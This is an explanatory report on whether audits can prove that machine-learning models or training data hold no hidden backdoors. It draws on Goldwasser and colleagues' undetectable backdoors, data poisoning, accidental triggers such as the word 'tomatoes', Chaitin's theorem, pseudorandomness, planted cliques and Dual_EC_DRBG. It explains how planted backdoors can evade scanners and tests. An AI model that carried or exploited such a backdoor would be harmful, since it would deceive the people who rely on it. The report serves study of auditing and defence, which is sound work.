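# Can audits certify that models or training data contain no hidden backdoors?

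## What would it mean to certify that there is no backdoor?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted behaviour that the model shows only on inputs meeting a condition the planter chose. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. The trigger is the input, or the feature of the input, that sets off the behaviour, such as a small sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in a film review. Researchers have planted many kinds of backdoor and built tools to look for them. A tool can show that a model has a backdoor by finding one, but if it finds nothing, either the model has none or the tool missed it.

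A certificate, meaning a statement backed by a proof that a named property holds under stated assumptions, would close that gap. Whether anyone can issue one for "this model contains no backdoor" depends on the exact property, who might have planted a backdoor, and what the auditor may inspect, and the phrase specifies none of these. Certification differs from detection, which is deciding whether someone has tampered with a given model or dataset, and from mitigation, which is making a possible backdoor ineffective whether or not anyone has detected it.

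Here, a model is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A trainer sets the weights by running a training algorithm on a collection of examples, called the training data, until the model's outputs fit the examples well. The resulting rule exists only as the weights, which a person cannot read the way a programmer reads code.

### A bank buys a loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem with the example of a bank that hires an outside company, Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired loan amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy without trusting Snoogle by running it on records withheld from Snoogle and counting the mistakes.

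Now suppose Snoogle has also built in a backdoor, so that a slight change to any application, say in the least significant bits of the requested amount, makes the classifier approve it. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise refuse. The accuracy check does not reveal the backdoor, because ordinary records almost never contain exactly the right bits.

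In the formal version a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One of them, Backdoor, does the training, and returns a classifier together with a secret key. The other, Activate, takes an input $x$ and the key and returns a nearby input $x'$, within some fixed distance of $x$, on which the classifier gives the opposite answer. (So the trigger need not be one fixed pattern. It can be a change that Snoogle works out afresh for each customer.)

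Snoogle is a powerful adversary, and the bank may have weaker ones. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, defines a threat model as what the adversary can do and what it wants to achieve. The notes list four things that an adversary might alter to create a backdoor: the training data, the random numbers that the training algorithm uses, the algorithm itself, and the finished model. Snoogle can alter all of them. A broker who sells the bank old loan records can alter only the data, and perhaps only a small part of it. The broker's method is data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. The lecture notes treat the case where the attacker changes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records and wants the model's accuracy to drop. Someone who poisons data to plant a backdoor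 wants the accuracy to stay the same, since a visible drop would prompt the bank to investigate. An audit that reliably catches the broker may be useless against Snoogle, so a certificate has to specify which adversary it covers.

The certificate also has to state what access the auditor had. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the auditor has the network's full architecture (its layout) and all its weights. In either case, the auditor may also have the training data, or access to the training process: the code, the random numbers, the logs, and perhaps a seat in the room during training. More access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. An auditor with every weight and a complete dataset still has only Snoogle's word that this was the dataset it used. Goldwasser and colleagues define a much weaker "statistic-access"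 auditor, who learns only averages such as the error rate. A bank that relies on the accuracy figure in a supplier's brochure has roughly this level of access.

### Four claims behind one phrase

The bank hires an auditor, and after some weeks a report arrives with "no backdoors" on its first page. That could stand for any of these:

1. The auditor searched for backdoors and found none.
2. No trigger in a named family works on this model.
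3. No test can tell this model from one that an honest trainer produced.
4. The training followed a stated procedure.

Two terms from the theory of proofs help to compare them. An audit is *sound* if it almost never certifies a model that lacks the property in question, and *complete* if it almost always certifies a model that has it. An auditor can trivially achieve perfect soundness by refusing every model, or perfect completeness by approving every model. It is hard to achieve both at once against the adversary named in the threat model.

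The search claim (number 1) is a report on the auditor's own efforts, and its value depends on how often the search finds backdoors that exist. Suppose that one in 100 models from companies like Snoogle has a backdoor, and that the search catches nine in ten of those and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000, which is well worth paying for. But if any backdoor in Snoogle's model would use a method that the search cannot catch, the chance is still 1 in 100, and the report would be the same. The nine-in-ten figure can only be measured on backdoors that somebody planted for practice, and there is no guarantee that Snoogle's would resemble them.

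The trigger-family claim (number 2) can be proved. Suppose the family is "any change to the last two digits of the requested amount". Each applicant has only 100 possible endings, so the auditor can try them all. For 50,000 past applicants, that means five million runs, which takes little compute with a small classifier. If no change turns a refusal into an approval, the auditor has proved the claim for those applicants. Proving the same claim for every possible applicant requires a mathematical argument about the weights instead of a list of runs. Either proof covers only the named family, so it wouldn't rule out a trigger that Snoogle had put in the address.

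### What a million passed tests prove

Random testing is the simplest search, and the one whose strength anyone can work out. Let $p$ be the fraction of inputs, in whatever distribution the tests come from, on which the model misbehaves. If the tests are independent, all $n$ of them pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} = \frac{2.996}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

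If the true failure rate were any higher than that, a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. So after $n$ passes and no failures the auditor can state, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. A million passes give three in a million. (For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6.)

This is a good guarantee against accidents. If the bank's next million applications come from the same distribution as the tests, it should expect no more than about three failures. But the guarantee holds only for that distribution, and someone who knows a backdoor's trigger chooses applications deliberately to include it.

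A language model makes the gap easy to see. Such a model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Let the vocabulary have 100,000 tokens and let the trigger be one particular sequence of ten. A random ten-token string matches it with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10} = 10^{-50}.$$

A million tests on random tokens have a $10^{-44}$ chance of hitting the ten-token trigger. An auditor who had run a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have a chance of about $4 \times 10^{-24}$. Longer test strings barely help, because a string of 1,000 tokens has 991 places where the trigger could start, which raises the chance only about a thousandfold. Testing on real text instead of random tokens would change these numbers, but whoever plants the backdoor can pick a phrase that nobody writes. The statement "the failure rate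 is below three in a million" is true of this backdoored model, whose actual rate is more than forty orders of magnitude lower, yet anyone who knows the ten tokens can make it misbehave every time.

Random tests can catch carelessly planted backdoors. If the loan trigger were a pattern of 20 bits, a random setting of those bits would match it about once in 1,050,000 tries, and a million tests would have a 61% chance of hitting it. The auditor would still have to notice the hit, and an approval looks wrong only when the applicant should have been refused.

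An auditor who has the model's weights can also search for a backdoor instead of testing blindly. Most backdoor scanners measure how the output responds to small changes in the input, then adjust the input step by step towards a suspicious answer. This makes the search far stronger, but the $3/n$ formula can't be used to calculate how much stronger, and someone who knows the scanner can plant a backdoor designed to evade it.

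### Telling Snoogle from an honest trainer

The indistinguishability claim (number 3) needs more care than the others because it can offer the least reassurance of the four, even though it sounds the most reassuring.

Training algorithms use random numbers, so the same trainer with the same data would produce a somewhat different model each time. Honest training therefore gives a probability distribution over models, $P$, and Snoogle's training gives another, $Q$. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

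$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A \, |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. The event $A$ can be any set of models, including the set that a given audit would certify. So if an audit certifies honest models with probability $c$ and Snoogle's with probability $s$, then $c - s$ is at most the total variation distance. At a distance of 0.02, an audit that certifies 99% of honest models must certify at least 97% of Snoogle's. When the distance is small, the two distributions are *statistically indistinguishable*, which means that no algorithm, however slow, can tell them apart with more than a small advantage.

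Cryptographers mostly work with a weaker notion, *computational indistinguishability*, which holds for two distributions when no efficient algorithm can tell them apart with more than a negligible advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in a size parameter $n$, and an advantage as negligible if it eventually drops below $1/n^k$ for every $k$.

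Two distributions can be almost as far apart as possible statistically and still be computationally indistinguishable. A generator that stretches a random 128-bit seed into a 1,000-bit string has at most $2^{128}$ possible outputs, out of $2^{1000}$ strings of that length. The total variation distance between its output and truly random bits is therefore at least $1 - 2^{-872}$, which is effectively 1. An observer with time to try all $2^{128}$ seeds could almost always tell the two apart. But for a well-designed generator, cryptographers believe that no feasible computation can do so noticeably better than random guessing.

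Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor *undetectable* when the models that Backdoor returns are computationally indistinguishable from those that honest training returns. The definition has black-box and white-box versions, depending on what the distinguishing algorithm may see. (Vaikuntanathan and colleagues also give the distinguisher the training data.) If the distinguisher is an efficient audit, $c - s$ is negligible, so no efficient audit with that access is both sound and complete against such a backdoor. An auditor's report that a classifier passes every test an honest one would pass would also be true of a classifier with an undetectable backdoor. Whether anyone can build such backdoors into realistic models is a separate question. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues constructed white-box undetectable backdoors for some simple networks.

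Statistical closeness would give the bank a much stronger guarantee, if the bank could get it. Let $A$ be the set of all classifiers that approve anyone whose application carries a certain pattern. If $Q$ is within 0.02 of $P$, Snoogle's training produces a classifier in $A$ at most two percentage points more often than honest training does. The same holds for every other bad property, including those nobody has thought of. Computational closeness gives this guarantee only for properties that an efficient algorithm can check, and no efficient algorithm can check whether a classifier has a well-hidden backdoor.

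Two obstacles remain. First, the bank holds only one classifier, which is very little evidence about the distribution it came from, so evidence for statistical closeness has to come from watching how Snoogle trains. Second, closeness limits how often bad models appear, but not what Snoogle knows. If honestly trained classifiers tend to have weaknesses that work like triggers, Snoogle can train honestly, look for one afterwards, and keep it secret.

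The procedure claim (number 4) is about how the model was trained and does not directly cover how it behaves. To verify it, the auditor watches the training and checks that Snoogle ran the stated algorithm on the stated data, with random numbers that Snoogle could not choose. Goldwasser and colleagues insist on this last condition because the trainer in their white-box constructions tampers only with the random numbers. Even a complete check does not show that the data are clean. If the broker poisoned the loan records, following the stated procedure produces a backdoored classifier, and the procedure claim is still true.

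### Backdoors that nobody planted

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* makes it harder to assume, as we have so far, that a model either has a backdoor or has none. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) downloaded 56 models that, as far as anyone knew, had been trained normally on clean data, and searched for inputs that behave like triggers. They found at least one in every model and 315 in total. Existing scanners, which were designed to find planted backdoors, could find at most 65 of them.

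Some of these accidental triggers are very simple. In one model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" reverses the classification of 90% of the test reviews, across one set of 25,000 and another of 1,066. In a standard image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture causes 93.82% of 50,000 test images to be assigned to the same wrong category. The deliberately planted patch that the paper uses for comparison covers 4.6%, about five times the area.

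Tao and colleagues say that a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is accurate on normal inputs but some fixed transformation makes it give the attacker's chosen answer on most inputs of a class, without changing how a person would classify those inputs. This definition does not depend on how the vulnerability arose. They trace the vulnerabilities that nobody planted mainly to the composition of the training datasets, with some influence from architecture and training method.

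The figure of 315 depends partly on how a trigger is defined. No program can compute what a person would see, so the working definition instead limits how far the altered input can be from the original on some measure of distance, and a looser limit admits more triggers. The claim that the 56 models were clean rests on where they came from. Half of the 40 image models were from the official site of PyTorch, a widely used software library, and the other half were from two popular GitHub repositories. Assuming that models from such sources are clean is reasonable for a study of this kind, but a certificate of clean origin would have to prove it. Neither point weakens the main finding much, because explaining it away would require someone to have planted backdoors in all 56 models.

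In the same paper, Tao and colleagues sorted the known image triggers into four classes, then guessed there might be another kind, a pattern in the image's frequency spectrum that shows up in the picture as something like raindrops or ripples. They searched 20 models for it and found triggers that worked on 89.40% of inputs on average. An auditor's proof that a model had no triggers in the four classes would not have ruled out this kind.

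"No backdoor" therefore has two meanings, which call for different audits. The first, about origin, is that nobody planted a backdoor. The film-review model meets this definition despite its response to "tomatoes". But it may be impossible to tell a model's origin from its weights, because when $P$ and $Q$ overlap, the same weights could have come from an honest trainer or from Snoogle. The second, about behaviour, is that no trigger works, whether or not anyone planted it. This is a property of the model itself, so a proof could in principle exist. But on the evidence of these 56 models, ordinary training does not produce models with this property, so nearly every model would fail a sound audit, and a bank that insisted on a certificate would have no classifier to use.

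This report keeps the narrower sense of "backdoor", a planted behaviour, because a planted backdoor can be designed to withstand a search. The bank loses the same money whether or not the weakness was planted, and Tao and colleagues lean towards ignoring origin when they compare backdoors to ordinary software vulnerabilities, which matter whether or not a programmer put them in on purpose. But origin affects what an auditor can find. A search found the 315 natural triggers, so a defender can find them too, before or after an attacker does. A planted backdoor can respond only to the holder of a secret key, as Goldwasser and colleagues stress when they contrast their backdoors with the errors that arise naturally in training. Behavioural searches work best on weaknesses that nobody designed to withstand them. Natural triggers still make it harder to recognise a planted backdoor by its behaviour.

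### Who asks for the assurance

Governments have begun to address backdoors in laws and policy plans, but these stop short of requiring a certificate that none exists. For AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's *Article 15* page says that technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and of pre-trained components. This is a duty to take measures, not to show that no backdoor exists. The same paragraph refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover a trainer whom the bank itself hired. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity, including Article 15. In the United States, according to Cybersecurity Dive,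 the AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for CAISI, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to help evaluate the risks of adversaries' AI systems in the American economy, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". Such an evaluation could end in nothing stronger than a search claim, and McDermott's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* describes the plan's goals as nonbinding. Illinois has gone furthest towards a compulsory audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as Senate Bill 315, requires large frontier developers (broadly, companies with annual revenue above \$500 million that train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations) to hire an independent auditor every year, from January 2028 at the earliest. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the otherwise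 similar regimes in California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the Act on managing catastrophic risks, and the lead auditor's signature certifies the results. That section covers the protection of unreleased weights against unauthorised modification but does not mention backdoors. The auditor therefore signs a procedure claim about the company's risk management as a whole, of which any particular training run is only a part.

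## Can anyone prove that data contain no hidden structure?

Suppose the bank's auditor wants to offer a stronger assurance than "I searched and found nothing". The most ambitious would be that the loan records contain no hidden pattern, which would rule out a trigger because a trigger is a kind of pattern. Mathematicians have had an exact definition of "no pattern" since the 1960s, and they have proved many results about when anyone can show that data meet it. Most of these results concern strings of 0s and 1s supposedly produced by coin tosses. Loan records are very different, so only some of the results apply to an audit.

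### The shortest program that prints a string

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$:

$$K(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

Here $U$ is a fixed programming language, $|p|$ is the length of the program $p$, and the program's running time is unlimited. Changing the language changes $K(x)$ by at most a constant, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) gives the example of 000101 repeated a million times, a six-million-bit string that a very short program can print. When a string has no pattern, the shortest program just quotes it, which takes about as many bits as the string itself. Kolmogorov and Chaitin independently proposed calling such strings random.

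Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, imagines a software company whose program can supposedly shrink every sufficiently long file to 90% of its size, and asks why nobody should buy it. The answer is a matter of counting. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits. To compress one of them by more than $c$ bits takes a program shorter than $n-c$ bits, and the number of those is

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-c-1} = 2^{\,n-c} - 1.$$

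Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in $2^c$ can be compressed by more than $c$ bits. For $c = 20$ that is fewer than one in 1,048,576, however long the strings are.

The count gives an auditor a good test for structure. If a supplier says that a string came from coin tosses, and the auditor finds a program for it that is 21 bits shorter than the string, then either the supplier is wrong or something less likely than one in a million has happened. (The auditor must choose the programming language before seeing the string. Otherwise the language could have a one-letter command that prints it.)

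### Chaitin's theorem

Proving that no shorter program exists is much harder than finding one. In *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, a nontechnical account from the same year, Chaitin recalls a programming course at Columbia University where the students competed to write the shortest solution to each exercise. Sometimes nobody could improve on the best entry. But to be sure that the shortest program for printing the prime numbers had, say, 28 instructions, the students needed a proof that nothing shorter worked, and they never managed even to sketch one.

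He later proved that the students had run into a fundamental limit. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules in which a computer can check every proof, and it is sound if it proves only true statements. For every sound formal system, there is a constant $L$, which depends on the system, such that the system cannot prove $K(x) > L$ for any string $x$, even though $K(x) > L$ is true of all but finitely many strings.

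The proof adapts the Berry paradox. The phrase "the smallest positive integer that no English phrase of fewer than a billion characters can define" defines that integer in about a hundred characters. In English this is only a curiosity, because "define" is vague. Chaitin made the paradox exact by replacing English phrases with programs and "define" with "print".

Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in the system, shortest first, checks each one, and stops at the first valid proof of a statement of the form "$K(x) > L$". It then prints that $x$. The program needs a description of the axioms and the proof checker, which takes some fixed number of bits $c$, and it needs the number $L$, which takes about $\log_2 L$ bits. For $L$ equal to a billion, $\log_2 L$ is only 30. So once $L$ is large enough, the whole program is shorter than $L$ bits:

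$$c + \log_2 L < L.$$

If the program ever stopped, it would print a string whose complexity is provably more than $L$, even though the program itself is shorter than $L$ bits. The proved statement would then be false, and a sound system proves no false statements. The program therefore searches forever, so no such proof exists.

For most natural choices of axioms and programming language, Shen puts the constant at no more than roughly 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. If a coin is tossed a million times, the counting argument shows that the chance of the resulting string having complexity of 100,000 or less is below $2^{-899{,}999}$. The string's complexity is almost certainly far above the constant, but the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove that it is above it. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates the same point with a smaller constant. If the complexity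 of ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, were 5,000, the great majority of 6,000-bit strings would have higher complexity, but ZFC could not prove this of any of them.

Stronger axioms can prove that a particular $n$-bit string is random, but Chaitin calculated that this takes about $n$ bits of axioms. A certificate for a gigabyte of data would rest on roughly a gigabyte of assumptions, and the bank would have to trust all of them. Monroe (2026), in *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints*, states that a fixed system can certify only finitely many sufficiently strong claims of incompressibility, although such claims are true of almost all long strings.

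Proving that structure is present is easier than proving that it is absent. Anyone who has a short program for $x$ can give it to the auditor, who runs it and checks that the output is $x$. The auditor can also search for such a program by running all programs in parallel and recording the shortest that has printed $x$ so far. The length of that program can only fall, and it eventually reaches $K(x)$. But nobody can tell in general when it has reached $K(x)$, because a shorter program may still be running, and it may eventually halt with output $x$ or never halt.

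### Structure that no fast test can find

Chaitin's theorem depends on programs that may run forever. An auditor might reasonably ignore those, because an attacker can't use structure that takes longer than the age of the universe to compute. So let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of $x$. Every run now ends, so an auditor can prove that no program up to a given length prints $x$ in time by trying every such program. There are about 2.2 trillion programs of at most 40 bits, and a large computer could try them all if the time limit is modest, but each extra bit doubles the number.

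A cryptographic generator uses this doubling. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and hard to invert on average. The usual candidate is multiplying two large primes, which is fast, while nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random seed into a long string that is computationally indistinguishable from coin tosses. Cryptographers have proved that pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do. Nobody has proved that either exists, though most of modern cryptography assumes it.

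Suppose a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a gigabyte (eight billion bits). If the generator's code takes 10,000 bits, the complexity of the output is at most about 10,256 bits, even with a time limit, provided the limit is long enough for the generator to run. By the definition above, the string is almost entirely structure. Yet a file-compression program will not shrink it, and it will pass statistical tests. An auditor who knows which generator produced it would still have to try up to $2^{256}$ seeds, or about $10^{77}$. At a billion billion seeds a second, that would take more than $10^{51}$ years. Someone who has the seed can prove the structure exists by running the generator, which takes a few seconds.

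*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) proves that this obstacle is equivalent to the difficulty of measuring structure: one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is "mildly hard on average". This means that for some polynomial $p$, every efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, fails to compute $K^t(x)$ on at least a fraction $1/p(n)$ of the strings of each sufficiently large length $n$. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit $t(n) \ge (1+\varepsilon)n$, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$.

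For one direction, they start from a simple function. Its input is a length $\ell$ and a string of bits; it runs the first $\ell$ bits as a program for $t(n)$ steps and outputs $\ell$ together with whatever the program has printed. Anyone who could reliably invert this function could compute $K^t(x)$ for most strings, by asking for a program of length 1 that prints $x$, then of length 2, and so on until the inversion succeeded. If computing $K^t$ is hard, then inverting the function must be hard too. (This gives a weakly one-way function, which an older theorem turns into a strong one.)

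In the other direction, suppose that one-way functions exist, which implies that pseudorandom generators do too. Earlier researchers knew that an algorithm that computed $K^t$ correctly for *every* string would break any such generator, since the generator's outputs have low $K^t$ and random strings almost always have high $K^t$. But an algorithm could be right about nearly all strings and still be wrong about every output of the generator, because those outputs are such a tiny share of all strings. Liu and Pass solved this problem with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed and keeps nearly all of the seed's randomness. Its outputs are common enough that an algorithm that is right about almost all strings must be right about many of the outputs.

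The theorem implies that an auditor cannot have a fast, reliable way to measure structure unless encryption fails, because private-key encryption and digital signatures both require one-way functions. Liu and Pass also point out that a good average score means little here. By the counting argument, an auditor who ignores the string and always reports that its complexity equals its length will be nearly right about almost every random string. They show that an efficient algorithm that did only slightly better than this would break one-way functions.

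Their theorem averages over coin-toss strings, whereas an auditor worries about strings that somebody may have made. Zimand (2024), in *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression*, comes closer to the auditor's situation. He proves that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficiently samplable source produces strings that are hard on average to compress to near their shortest possible length. The source in his proof resembles an audit. With equal probability, it outputs either a truly random string of $n$ bits or the output of a generator whose seed has at most $n^{1/3}$ bits. For a million-bit string, the seed has at most 100 bits. Any compressor that came close to the optimum often enough would reveal which strings came from the generator.

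### A planted group in a random graph

Structure can also be hard to find when nobody has used cryptography to disguise it, as in the planted clique problem. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among 10,000 people know each other. Some small *cliques*, groups in which everyone knows everyone else, arise by chance. Someone may then choose $k$ people at random and introduce them all to one another. An auditor who has only the list of acquaintances must determine whether this has happened.

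With $n$ people, the largest natural clique has close to $2\log_2 n$ members when $n$ is very large. According to *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025), this is also the size above which an auditor with unlimited time can identify the planted group. For $n = 10{,}000$ the formula gives 26.6, so a planted clique of 27 should stand out, and it does so very clearly. There are about $9 \times 10^{79}$ ways to choose 27 people, and the chance that all 351 pairs in a given group know each other is $2^{-351}$. The expected number of natural cliques of that size is therefore about $2 \times 10^{-26}$.

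But the auditor has to find it among those $9 \times 10^{79}$ groups. A quick method is to look for people who know unusually many others. On average a person knows about 5,000 people, with a standard deviation of 50. A member of a planted clique of size $k$ knows all $k-1$ other members instead of about half of them, which adds roughly $k/2$ to the total. When $k$ is 100, the addition is about one standard deviation, and the members as a group begin to stand out. When $k$ is 27, it is only 13, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and this method can't distinguish them from the other 9,973 people. The square root arises because the standard deviation is $\sqrt{n}/2$, so $k$ has to be of the order of $\sqrt{n}$, which is 100 here, for the addition to be noticeable.

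Better methods improve on this only by a constant factor. They can find cliques of size $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$, but the running time grows steeply as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. An auditor with enough computing time could therefore find cliques somewhat smaller than 100 in a graph of this size. The gap between the two thresholds widens as the graph grows. They are about 40 and 1,000 for a million people, and about 80 and a million for a trillion.

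Nobody has proved that a fast method for finding smaller cliques is impossible. The conjecture that none exists rests on decades of failed attempts and on proofs that several broad classes of algorithm fail. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted $\Theta(\sqrt{n})$-cliques* (2026) surveys this evidence and lists other problems shown to be hard if planted clique is hard, including finding a hidden community in a network and sparse principal component analysis (finding a few variables that drive the variation in a large table). Planting several small cliques instead of one does not seem to help the auditor. For two of the classes of algorithm, according to *Multiple Planted Structures Below $\sqrt{n}$* (2026), the difficulty depends on the total number of planted people, much as if they formed a single group.

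The planter only has to list the 27 names, and anyone can then check the 351 pairs in a few minutes. Some of the backdoors that researchers have since designed for neural networks depend on a planted structure being easier to check than to find.

### The trapdoor in a random-number standard

Encryption keys come from random-number generators, so a hidden weakness in a generator could help anyone who knows about it work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included the generator Dual_EC_DRBG. It uses points on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points one can add together and multiply by whole numbers. The standard specified two points, $P$ and $Q$, but did not explain how they were chosen.

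At each step the generator has a secret number $r$. It computes the point $rQ$, drops 16 bits from one coordinate, and outputs the rest. It also computes $rP$, which gives the next secret number. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out what would follow if somebody knew a number $d$ for which $P = dQ$. That person could see one block of output, try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover $rQ$, and multiply by $d$:

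$$d(rQ) = r(dQ) = rP.$$

Anyone who knows $d$ can predict all later output from about 32 bytes. Cryptographers believe that nobody can feasibly compute $d$ from $P$ and $Q$, but whoever chose the points could have started with $d$ and used it to compute one point from the other.

On the curve that the standard used, such a $d$ exists for every choice of $P$ and $Q$. An honestly chosen pair and a rigged pair can be the same two points, and the generator's output is then the same too. The only difference is whether someone knows $d$. Even an auditor with unlimited computing power could calculate $d$ but could not tell whether anyone already knew it.

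Shumow and Ferguson did not claim that anyone had rigged the points, and the generator stayed in the standard. Nobody has ever published $d$, but in September 2013 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency had worked to get a weakness into the standard. NIST then advised against using the generator and later removed it.

Evidence of how NIST's points were generated could have settled the matter in 2006. Cryptographers often take the constants in their designs from a public recipe, such as the first digits of $\pi$, to show that they had no room to choose convenient ones. A constant with a short, natural description is reassuring because it is not random, and a designer who picks from a handful of obvious recipes is unlikely to find one that also hides a trapdoor. A constant that looks perfectly random could have been produced by any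 method, including one that plants a trapdoor.

Random strings need the same kind of evidence. Aaronson explains in *The Quest for Randomness* that Kolmogorov complexity could in principle certify that a string came from a random process, but this is of limited use in practice because nobody can compute it. People instead certify the source. If witnesses watch a fair coin land a million times, then by the counting argument the probability that the resulting string is compressible by more than 20 bits is below one in a million, and they need not examine the string. In its later rules for hardware sources of randomness, NIST accordingly asks the maker to explain the physical process and why it is unpredictable, as well as to run statistical tests on the output. Physicists can even certify randomness from devices they don't trust, using John Bell's theorem about correlations between separated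 particles. But they still have to make sure that the devices could not communicate during the experiment, which they cannot determine from the numbers alone.

### From coin tosses to loan records

Even honest bank loan records have structure. Incomes vary with age, addresses repeat, and people ask for round sums, so a compression program might shrink the file to a fifth of its size even if nothing is wrong. An auditor therefore has to determine whether the records contain *extra* structure, beyond what honest records would have, and whether it does harm. Both requirements change what the theorems can contribute.

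The counting argument survives the first change almost intact. Let $D$ be the reference, a probability distribution that describes honest records. A dataset $x$ with probability $D(x)$ has an ideal code length of $\log_2(1/D(x))$ bits; for coin tosses this is just the length of the string. In the paper on compression, Zimand includes a short proof that if $x$ really is drawn from $D$, then

$$\Pr\left[K(x) \ge \log_2\frac{1}{D(x)} - \Delta\right] \ge 1 - 2^{-\Delta}.$$

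This version of $K$ counts only programs that mark their own end. So at most about one honest dataset in a million can be compressed to 20 or more bits below its ideal length. Coin tosses are the special case in which all strings are equally likely.

For example, suppose a broker has sold the bank a million records, and 200 of them contain the same 20-bit pattern in digits that ought to be random. An auditor who spots the pattern can write it down once and leave it out of the 200 records, which saves about 3,980 bits. Recording which 200 records contained it takes about 2,740 bits, leaving a saving of about 1,200. A small unpacking program uses some of those bits, and the final saving measures the strength of the evidence. If it is 300 bits, honest records would have allowed such a saving with a probability of at most $2^{-300}$, which is, for practical purposes, proof of extra structure.

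However, it is a proof only if the reference is right. Nobody knows the exact distribution of honest loan applications, and an approximate one will leave out many innocent regularities. For example, 200 applicants may have used the same online calculator, which fills in those digits in the same way. The auditor's saving shows that the records did not come from $D$, but that may be only because $D$ described the bank's customers poorly. Any surplus structure in coin tosses is suspicious, but an auditor will find plenty of it in real data, and most will have an ordinary explanation.

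Chaitin's theorem also holds here, but it matters less. Suppose the reference is an older collection of records $y$ instead of a distribution, and let $K(x\,|\,y)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when it can read $y$. Shen describes this quantity, the conditional complexity, as the shortest message that would convey $x$ to a friend who already has $y$. The Berry program works as before if it can also read $y$, so a fixed sound system still cannot prove that $K(x\,|\,y)$ is larger than some constant. An auditor can therefore never prove that the new records contain no structure beyond the old ones.

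But an auditor who only wants to rule out a backdoor doesn't need to prove that the data contain no hidden structure. The complexity of data doesn't determine whether they are harmful. If the bank trained its classifier on synthetic records from a published program with a published seed, the records would have very low complexity, and the auditor could regenerate and check every one. If the broker overwrote 200 records with random values and marked them all "approved", the complexity would probably go up. So even though nobody can prove a string random, it doesn't follow that nobody can prove a dataset or a model free of backdoors. Chaitin's theorem rules out one very strong certificate but leaves narrower claims open to proof, such as that no change to the last two digits flips a decision. Rice's theorem, which concerns what programs do and not how short they are, raises a separate obstacle.

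The results on pseudorandomness also apply to any reference that a computer can sample from. If a program turns coin tosses into realistic loan records, running it on the output of a good generator instead produces records that no efficient test can tell from the old kind, because such a test could also tell the generator's output from coin tosses. The new records have extra structure that no feasible audit will find. It is hard to say what harm this structure does, because the share of bad approvals, or anything else that an efficient test can measure, is the same as before. Engineers routinely train models with pseudorandom numbers expanded from a short seed, so honestly trained models have such hidden structure too. It becomes dangerous when somebody can benefit from knowing the seed, as with the number $d$.

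The broker would find this kind of concealment hard to exploit. He could replace the fixed 20-bit pattern with one that differs from record to record, computed from the rest of the record with a secret key, and no efficient auditor could distinguish it from noise. But the training algorithm is also efficient, so it couldn't learn to predict those 20 bits from the records either. If it did, its success would be a test that distinguishes them from noise, which contradicts the assumption. Snoogle avoids this problem because it can put the keyed structure directly into the model, without the training algorithm having to discover it. The theory of pseudorandomness is therefore more worrying for a bank that buys a finished model than for one that buys data and trains its own, though the broker has other ways to hide poison, which rely on small numbers of altered records rather than on cryptography.

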